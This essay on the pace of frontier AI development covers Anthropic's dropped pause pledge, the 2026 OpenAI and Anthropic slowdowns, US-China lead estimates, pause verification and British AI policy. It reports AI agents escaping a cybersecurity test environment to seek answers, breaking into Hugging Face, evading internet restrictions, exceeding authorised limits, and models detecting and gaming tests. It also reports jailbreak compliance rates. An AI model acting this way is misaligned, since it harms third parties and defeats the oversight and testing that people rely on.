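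OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries, found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. This seems to call for more testing time. But the length of a review doesn't show whether a company shortened it to beat a competitor or because it had automated the work.

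### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic is a clearer case, because it promised to pause training under certain conditions and then withdrew the promise. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 contained no such commitment.

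Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change:

1. The evidence about danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
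2. Washington had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on safety was slow.
3. The strictest precautions might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report which says that the highest level of protection against theft of a model is "currently not possible", and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic spoke more directly about competition to the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

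In the July 2026 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competitors to be careless, before any of them had forced the choice. Similarly, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race because each expects the others to.

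Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones. The first two cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or that had dramatically sped up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
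| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the case that worries most critics of the race, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations outside the table. It added this possibility to the policy in April.

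The top row also matters for the argument about China, because Anthropic compares itself with all competitors, wherever they are based. If American models were two years ahead of Chinese ones but OpenAI was two months behind Anthropic, Anthropic would have everything it asks Washington for and would still probably not have a lead big enough to oblige it to delay.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models. GovAI's first reaction was still rather negative. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but gave it credit for admitting this before it broke any. That credit seems deserved, but a pledge to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company, and this was the pledge that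 could have hurt Anthropic the most.

Competition has both eroded precautions and spread them. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first, and that some companies copied its filters against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. A company may copy a precaution because customers expect it or because it would look careless without it. But the precautions that spread this way have been fairly cheap. Anthropic says it met its third safety level "at reasonable costs", while the promise it dropped concerned levels it might not be able to afford.

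### The slowdown of summer 2026

Within months of Anthropic's change, both companies were pausing some of their work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown bug to escape the environment of a cybersecurity test and look for the answers. They then got into Hugging Face's systems, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* describes. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported.

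On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This concern was separate from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI said Astra had played no part. The company slowed Astra's development "as required by the company's preparedness framework" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

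Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold and stopped some research in which models could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, told reporters that the company would meet higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

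OpenAI did delay the large run, but only briefly, and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it prepared to release the model with stronger safeguards.

Under a stricter-sounding rule in the 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But in August, some Astra training and evaluation continued in environments that met the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that those requirements were the safeguards the framework asked for. If so, the company wrote both the rule and the standard for meeting it, then judged its own compliance.

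Anthropic took longer to act. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 19 August the company saw no need to pause. By 31 August it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and moved engineers to security work.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withdrawing a planned product hurts a company more than delaying a training run, because it also gives customers a reason to look at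 competitors.

### What made them slow down

Incidents best explain why the companies slowed down. OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cited the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, and the company paused in September, within days of another escape. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The companies had known about such dangers in theory for years but had mostly kept going until something went wrong.

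Astra is a partial exception. It had not attacked anybody when OpenAI slowed its development. The company acted on a test result and a threshold it had written in advance. A voluntary framework can therefore change what a company does, at least for a few weeks.

No statute seems to have required the pauses. Fear of lawsuits, which David Sacks had cited as a reason for caution, may have mattered more. Companies rarely admit to that motive, so its absence from their statements isn't good evidence against it.

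A company's concern for its reputation with investors gives it reason to keep its software from breaking into other companies, but also to keep its sales growing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's worry is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had not delayed the sale.

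A comfortable lead does little to explain the pauses. Kimi K3 had cut China's lag to about five months in July, just before they began. OpenAI wasn't comfortably ahead of its US rivals either. Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI "at its own game", and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration. If companies could be cautious only with a large lead, OpenAI should have kept going.

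However, two weeks is only about a tenth of a five-month lead, and OpenAI paused only part of its work. The episode shows that a company can withstand a short delay in a close race, but not whether it would wait six months, or would have waited at all without an embarrassing incident.

Pachocki apparently didn't want OpenAI to slow down alone. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), he called for a slowdown across the industry on 6 September. The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were working 3.1 days for every human workday. If agents speed up research as that figure suggests, a company will lose more progress with each week of delay than before, and pausing alone will become harder.

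### Safety practice in Chinese laboratories

Public evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories do less safety work than the leading American ones, or at least disclose less of it. Anthropic reports in its *2028* paper that only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. None had published evaluations of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

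A laboratory might run tests without publishing the results, particularly if its government cares more about other things. A company could also put a lot of work into China's mandatory security assessments without learning whether its model can help with a weapon.

Tests by outsiders avoid this problem. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, gave models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of the requests, while the American models CAISI chose for comparison complied with 8%. DeepSeek has since released newer models, but Anthropic says the pattern has continued. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier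 models did.

Anthropic and the American government both have a stake in the result of this comparison, but a gap as wide as 94% to 8% would be hard to produce just by choosing favourable comparison models. However, testing with one jailbreak can't show how a model would hold up against others.

If DeepSeek had trained its open-weight model R1-0528 to refuse as often as the American models, it would have stopped many casual users from doing harm, but not a criminal able to remove the safeguards. When an open-weight model has dangerous abilities, the decision to release its weights matters more than its refusal rate, whether the developer is Chinese or American.

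Chinese companies may skip precautions because they are behind, as the follower does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, or because they lack staff and compute. DeepSeek has far fewer staff than Anthropic, and its shortage of compute would make monitoring like OpenAI's much harder to run. If compute is the constraint, export controls might leave Chinese models both weaker and less carefully supervised.

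A fairer test would compare Chinese laboratories with American companies that are about as far behind the leaders. If those American companies were equally careless, being behind would be the more likely cause of the carelessness. If they were more careful, Chinese law, money or attitudes would be more to blame. Attitudes may be changing. Anthropic says that a growing number of researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles are concerned about safety, but that their practices have not caught up.

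### Pressure from China or from American rivals

American companies have both kinds of competitor at once, so most of their decisions fit either explanation. A few cases help to separate them.

The oldest case is OpenAI's superintelligence team, which the company dissolved in May 2024. Chinese models had only just passed GPT-4 then, and DeepSeek had not yet released R1, so few people at OpenAI were probably worried about Chinese competition. Leike complained about products, and most of the companies competing with OpenAI's products were American.

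The companies' written rules don't single out China either. OpenAI's clause applies if "another frontier AI developer" takes risks, and Anthropic's commitments refer to "competitors". A careless release by xAI or Meta could trigger OpenAI's clause as easily as one by Moonshot.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work within about six weeks of the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. If Chinese competition were the main thing stopping American companies from being careful, the release should have made them hurry. The pauses are only weak evidence against that, because the incidents happened at the same time and the companies might have paused for longer if Kimi K3 had been worse. But they suggest that a close Chinese rival doesn't rule out caution.

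Amodei blames commerce for at least part of the problem. In a passage Karpf quotes, he warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf agrees, and describes a contest for market share and investors' money. Anthropic's policy paper puts more emphasis on pressure from Chinese laboratories. So far the evidence for commercial pressure is stronger, perhaps because Chinese companies have not yet taken many of the best-paying customers. If they start to win those customers with cheap models, the two kinds of pressure will be hard to distinguish.

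China has had a clearer effect through American policy. One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause was that this policy had come to favour competitiveness over safety, and fear of China is a large part of the case for it. As a result, companies that might accept a common rule don't get one, and each has to guess what the others will do. Chinese competition can therefore weaken safety at Anthropic even if Anthropic never loses a customer to DeepSeek.

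Bengio and colleagues conclude that most efforts to manage AI's risks remain voluntary, although a few governments have begun to turn some practices into law. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did. Congress could prevent this by law for every American developer without Beijing's agreement. If most of the pressure to weaken safety work comes from American rivals, such a law would relieve most of it, even though it wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

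## How far the West could slow down and keep its lead

An American law that slowed development would leave Chinese companies free to catch up. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and supporters of pacing want far more time. How long the United States could slow down and keep its lead depends partly on what kind of advantage it has. A pause uses up a lead of a few months, but the United States would still have any advantage that came from a larger stock of chips.

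The available estimates suggest that America could slow down considerably for several months without losing its lead, and for longer if it kept its advantage in chips and protected its models from theft. They give much less reason to think it could stay ahead if it stopped completely for a year or more.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which had alarmed him. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

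He thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could put extra time to good use. He proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and they report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
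2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and look for ways to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei wrote that the second step, pacing among democracies, "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

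This limit is a problem for Amodei's own plan. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead is only several months. By his estimate, democracies could get that extra time only by making the lead much longer or by persuading China to slow down as well. Anthropic hopes for a lead of a year or two by 2028, but Amodei fears a dangerous swarm within a year.

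On 30 November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Even the first step has proved harder than it sounded. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access an employee has.

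Trump rejected the September essay because he wanted to win, and Beijing rejected it because of the chip controls it proposed. Leavy objected more specifically that the plan assumes every model has an owner who can test it before release and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. China already leads in those models, and Leavy notes that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. His objection would be serious if the rules covered every model, but Congress could write them to cover only the most powerful ones.

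Karpf asked why anyone should let the AI industry police itself. Amodei partly agrees, and wrote in his second essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

### The price of ordinary safety rules

Opponents of regulation often treat any safety rule as a threat to the lead. Scott Alexander tried to work out the actual price in November 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. These would make the largest companies publish safety policies, leave whistleblowers alone, test for dangerous abilities and tell the government what they find. His estimate goes as follows:

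1. Two non-profit organisations that run such tests, METR and Apollo Research, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work itself.
2. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add a thousandth at most.
3. People who work in AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training costs.
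4. He added another 1% for the rules that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.
5. America had about ten times China's compute. With costs 2% higher, it could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. If equal multiples of compute are worth equal amounts of time, the 2% is worth three to six days.

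Chip exports matter far more by this estimate. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 a month later. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, so the sales have probably reduced America's advantage less than projected.

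Alexander also points out that some safety rules could lengthen the lead. A company that protects its models from hackers also protects them from Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. He worries more about rules for the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI, because those rules could slow adoption, where he expects China to be strongest.

His estimate is persuasive for the laws he looked at, which mostly require tests and paperwork. It doesn't cover pacing rules, which are meant to cause delay. Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks, at least seven times the delay he calculated for all those laws combined.

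### Counting the lead in months or in chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) assesses how a real slowdown in AI research would affect American security. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and that companies would go on selling and using AI in the meantime.

According to Parrack, people worry too much about a few months' lead in research and too little about compute, of which America has about nine times as much as China. The two measures give different answers about how far the West could slow down. If an American laboratory is six months ahead of a Chinese one and has no other advantage, it can stop for six months before the Chinese laboratory catches up.

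But the American laboratory also has more compute, about 3.5 times as much by Parrack's estimate for leading laboratories. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root. If both laboratories normally spend the same share of their compute on research, the American one has these choices:

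| American research compute, as a multiple of the Chinese laboratory's | Cut from full effort | American research speed, as a multiple of Chinese speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | None | 1.9 |
| 2 | 43% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 71% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.7 |

The American laboratory would still pull further ahead with a 43% cut, and would keep its six-month lead indefinitely with a 71% cut. Even an 86% cut would shrink the lead by only about 0.3 months each month, so the laboratory would stay in front for about 20 months.

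The example is too optimistic because it leaves out copying. If American laboratories already do research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing quickly, but by most measures it has shrunk since 2024. Chinese companies must be getting some of their progress from something other than their own research, so an American laboratory that only matched their research speed would probably see its lead shrink.

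Compute is also useful for running models, and this advantage doesn't depend on a research lead. If American and Chinese models were equally good, America could still run about nine times as many of them, in its economy and if necessary in its armed forces. If China had one unit of compute and America nine, and China and an American laboratory each used half a unit for research, America would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. However, the American compute belongs to companies that rent much of it to customers, and nobody knows whether nine AI defenders can stop one good attacker.

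Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a company down overall. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A company with a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. Avoiding such setbacks could plausibly offset a small slowdown, but a company that cut its research by 70% would need to avoid a great many of them to make up for the lost work.

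### Three ways the compute argument could fail

One of the three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute in a single programme while American companies kept theirs separate. Parrack's figures somewhat weaken this objection, because each leading American laboratory could match half of China's total compute with a small fraction of its own. A pooled Chinese programme would still be a stronger competitor than any Chinese company today.

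Another objection is that export controls might fail while America was slowing down. This one is harder to answer, because the whole argument depends on the compute ratio. If the ratio between the two laboratories in the example fell from 3.5 to two, the American one could cut its research by only 50%, instead of 71%, before losing its advantage in speed. A government that wanted to slow AI development would therefore have good reason to tighten its chip controls first. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres.

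The last risk is that America might misjudge its pace and let China get ahead by accident. America would still have more compute, which it could move back into research. Even if its models were no better than China's, it could run many more of them. But recovery would take time, and by then AI would be speeding up China's research too. The compute advantage would let America recover from a small mistake, provided that somebody noticed it within a few months.

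### Why the follower slows down too

Amodei's rule assumes that Chinese companies would keep the same pace if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk argues that they wouldn't, because they depend on American work. They distil American models and copy proven methods, and they can buy specialised training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the Institute for Progress's finding that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If AI improves with compute as it has in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow America at all. The evidence on distillation is scarce, and other estimates vary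 a good deal.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the same idea with two countries. It uses Gan's account of the "takeoff period", when AI increasingly does AI research, and adds a follower that does its own research and also learns from the leader. Each month, the follower picks up about a tenth of what the leader knows and it doesn't. At the start, the follower is six months behind, and 81% of its progress comes from the leader.

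If the leader stops completely, the follower gains quickly at first, then slows as there is less left to copy and it has to rely on its own slower research. With Gan's numbers, a leader with a six-month lead can stop for almost 12 months before the follower catches up. The follower closes about 60% of the gap in the first six months.

However, the 12 months are an assumption. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much the follower must be copying for both to be true. They also require American research to be more than seven times as fast as Chinese research at the same level of capability. Parrack estimates a ratio of 1.9 for two laboratories. If Parrack's estimate is closer, China depends less on copying than Gan supposes and would catch a stopped leader sooner. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch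 up in 4.4 months.

Both accounts suggest that a partial slowdown is safer than a complete stop. ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing new models. If copying American models saves China six months, and American companies delay release by six more months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new material to copy, and the gap between the countries' best models may hardly change. But such a rule wouldn't slow the development of more capable models inside the companies, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test rather than a commercial product.

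### When one country's rules raise everyone's risk

Slowing down without losing the lead doesn't necessarily make the world safer. In Gan's model a catastrophe can start in either country, and the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. A rule can therefore make American laboratories safer but increase the total danger if it gives a less careful rival time to build equally powerful AI.

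Gan found this effect for two domestic rules, one that caps the risk laboratories may take in any month and one that delays the use of new models in AI research. Both lower the chance of a catastrophe in the leading country. But they slow development mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when AI is most powerful, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that reserve some compute for other uses spread the delay across the whole period, which gives the follower less chance to catch up at that stage.

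This is the best argument for Amodei's view that the lead limits how cautious democracies can be on their own. The timing of a slowdown matters as well as its length, since a country that slows down early takes less of this risk than one that waits until its models are close to superhuman. But the result assumes that China would keep racing and take little interest in safety. The effect would be weaker if American companies published their safety methods and Chinese laboratories adopted them.

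### How large a lead would be enough

A policy of getting ahead first and slowing down afterwards needs a point at which the slowdown begins. Qian could not find one on her visit to Washington. Several people told her that stricter export controls and defences against distillation would make America more comfortable with pacing, but the policies gave her the impression that the desired lead was "the larger, the better".

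She thinks this problem is more about psychology than capability. Tests keep showing China some months behind, but people who fear losing look for a hidden Chinese advantage. When one fear proves exaggerated, another replaces it, so no measured lead ever satisfies them. "Get ahead first" then becomes a permanent argument against slowing down. She also notes that one way to widen the gap is to advance American AI, including by having AI improve itself, which is what Amodei wants to slow down.

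One objection to slowing down is that nobody knows how large the lead is, and that it could disappear suddenly. Estimates differ by several months, Chinese companies may have better models than they have released, and a new method could let them do more with the chips they have. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can copy or steal most of it overnight, and points out that the leading companies aren't on course to protect their models from a foreign government. Anyone who accepts these points will want a large margin for error in deciding how far to slow down.

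But a government could still choose a specific margin. For example, it might slow American laboratories while the best Chinese model was at least four months behind on an agreed set of tests, and let them speed up if the gap fell to two. Theft is also a poor reason to race. A spy who steals the best American model wipes out a two-year lead as completely as a six-month one, so the remedy is better security, and Parrack argues that pacing would give companies time to install it. The uncertainty justifies stopping short of Amodei's limit, but not waiting for a lead of unspecified size. Qian's question still has no official answer.

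### Promising not to use a lead

A larger lead might also frighten China into attacking before it was too late. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reduce that danger. They use "restraint" to mean convincing adversaries that America would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They do not mean a promise to build AI more slowly.

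A promise like this is hard to believe for two reasons. First, the temptation to break it would be great. Breaking a promise usually damages a government's reputation, but a country able to dominate all others might not care. Second, governments change. China might trust the current president's intentions and still worry about the next president's, or about what overwhelming power would do to anyone who held it.

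Patell and Guest therefore look for promises that would hurt whoever broke them or that would be impossible to break. America could make public commitments, so that voters and allies would notice if it went back on them. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how their models behave. Congress could use its war powers, and the government could change which officials may use the most powerful systems and how. Hardware might one day prevent AI from having certain capabilities. Hardware that made an attack impossible would be more convincing than a verbal promise, but most ideas of that kind depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

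According to the paper, no such promise would fully reassure a country that was certain America was about to gain total dominance and wanted to use it, but real governments will probably be less certain. If China's leaders doubt that AI can make anyone dominant, or expect to catch up eventually, a modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war. America made a similar choice during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

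Restraint would complement pacing, since a slower American advance gives China less reason to panic. But restraint conflicts with official language about "global dominance".

### Why a verified pause has a time limit

If the United States and China slowed down together, neither would have to give up its lead. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. The two countries would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. Each side would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, laboratories would train models only at audited sites, and researchers would do their work openly.

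Gan asks how long such a pause could last. Both countries benefit from it because they avoid danger and expense without falling behind a rival. But each can also gain by secretly resuming work, so each needs inspectors who will detect cheating by the other early enough for it to respond.

A pause in research doesn't stop anyone from building data centres. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whether or not laboratories are using it to improve AI. If China broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which America had paused, but after two years it would have so much more compute that it would need only 5.7 months. America would then have less time to detect the breach and react, so it would need more inspectors.

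Each country will pay for inspections only while they cost less than it gains from the pause. Gan calculates that they will no longer cost less once the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, in the 19th month of the pause.

| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries would keep to it |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do matched safety research, which inspectors verify | 25.5 months |
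| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | They would never start |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, nearly twice as long as the best of these cases. The exact figures depend on values that Gan assumed for what each government gains and loses, so they can't predict when a real treaty would fail. The mechanism is more believable than the figures. An agreement that covers research but not chips becomes harder to police every month, and a limit on new data centres would slow that process.

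In the model, a follower with as much compute as the leader catches up so fast that the leader needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If Washington ended its chip controls, as China wants, in return for a pause, the pause would therefore be harder to enforce.

Gan counts only the money and staff that inspections need. A government might refuse inspections however little they cost, because inspectors who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn what the armed forces are doing there. Political scientists have suggested that this is one reason arms control agreements are rare.

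### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but only about steps much smaller than a pause. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade, led the first dialogue in the United States in September 2026. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

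On 10 November, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the US and China would go on competing but needed to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, so they would exchange methods for testing advanced models and warn each other directly about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert.

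United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that China and the US had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen eight days earlier, so accounts of their summit can't show whether the round went ahead or what it produced.

The summit produced one understanding. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, which is broader and vaguer. Bessent's wording would allow a person to approve every machine recommendation within seconds. Kitsch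 Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless the two sides define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

The new chip restrictions came three days before the leaders met, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to them. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 20 November Trump said the two countries could build safeguards together, and added that "Whoever wins SI wins", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports.

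An alert channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't under attack. But neither the channel nor the military understanding limits what anyone may train or gives inspectors access to a data centre. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

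## Britain between American firms and China

Britain is not part of the talks between Washington and Beijing, and no British-owned company trains a model close to the best American or Chinese ones. Even so, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Britain was "in a race for the future" (*Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). In June 2026, she said the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI" (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*).

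Britain can't win the AI race in the sense that Trump means, but its ministers can affect how much control the country has over AI that foreigners build, which parts of the industry it supplies, and how well it protects itself from AI's dangers.

### The argument that Britain is losing ground

Kendall made the argument at length in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech she gave on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. She said that the countries that pull ahead are those that master "the defining currency of their age", which was once navies, railways or power grids and is now AI. She called AI the engine of both economic and hard power. She said that the capabilities of AI models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, and that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% a year earlier.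 She concluded that Britain needed "greater control".

The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) had made a similar case about data centres and electricity. The institute, founded by the former prime minister, expects that by 2030 fewer than five countries will have the money, compute and electricity to train and run the most advanced models. It estimates that Britain has about 3% of the world's computing power, and that America has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputers.

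This argument combines a fear of falling behind China with a fear of depending on a few American companies. In April, Kendall said little about China except that it had poured billions into chips to catch up. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, gave the most specific warning in November. It told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and said China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

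That is a reason to fear an attack, but Britain may not need to build a model as good as China's in response, because it can also defend itself by repairing its software. The ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two government pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that much of the technology that will shape Britain's economy and security comes from abroad, and that if the British state can't control it, British voters can't either. People who mainly fear this dependence will want Britain to use less American AI. Those who mainly fear a Chinese cyberattack will want it to use more, because the best models for finding software flaws are American.

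### Where the figures come from

The 3% and the 75% measure different things. The British figure covers all the country's data centres, including those that run websites and payrolls, and the institute says that much of this capacity isn't optimised for AI. The American figure, from a study by Epoch AI, covers only supercomputers built for AI. News reports such as UKTN's *Urgent overhaul of UK AI infrastructure needed, report warns* (2025) still present the two figures together.

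| Claim | Who made it, and when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has about 3% of the world's computing power | Tony Blair Institute, July 2025 | All British data centres, about 1.8 gigawatts |
| America has about 75% of AI supercomputers, China about 15% and everyone else about 10% | Epoch AI, cited by the Tony Blair Institute in July 2025 | Large computers built for AI |
| Five companies control 70% of AI compute | Kendall, April 2026 | She named neither the companies nor her source |

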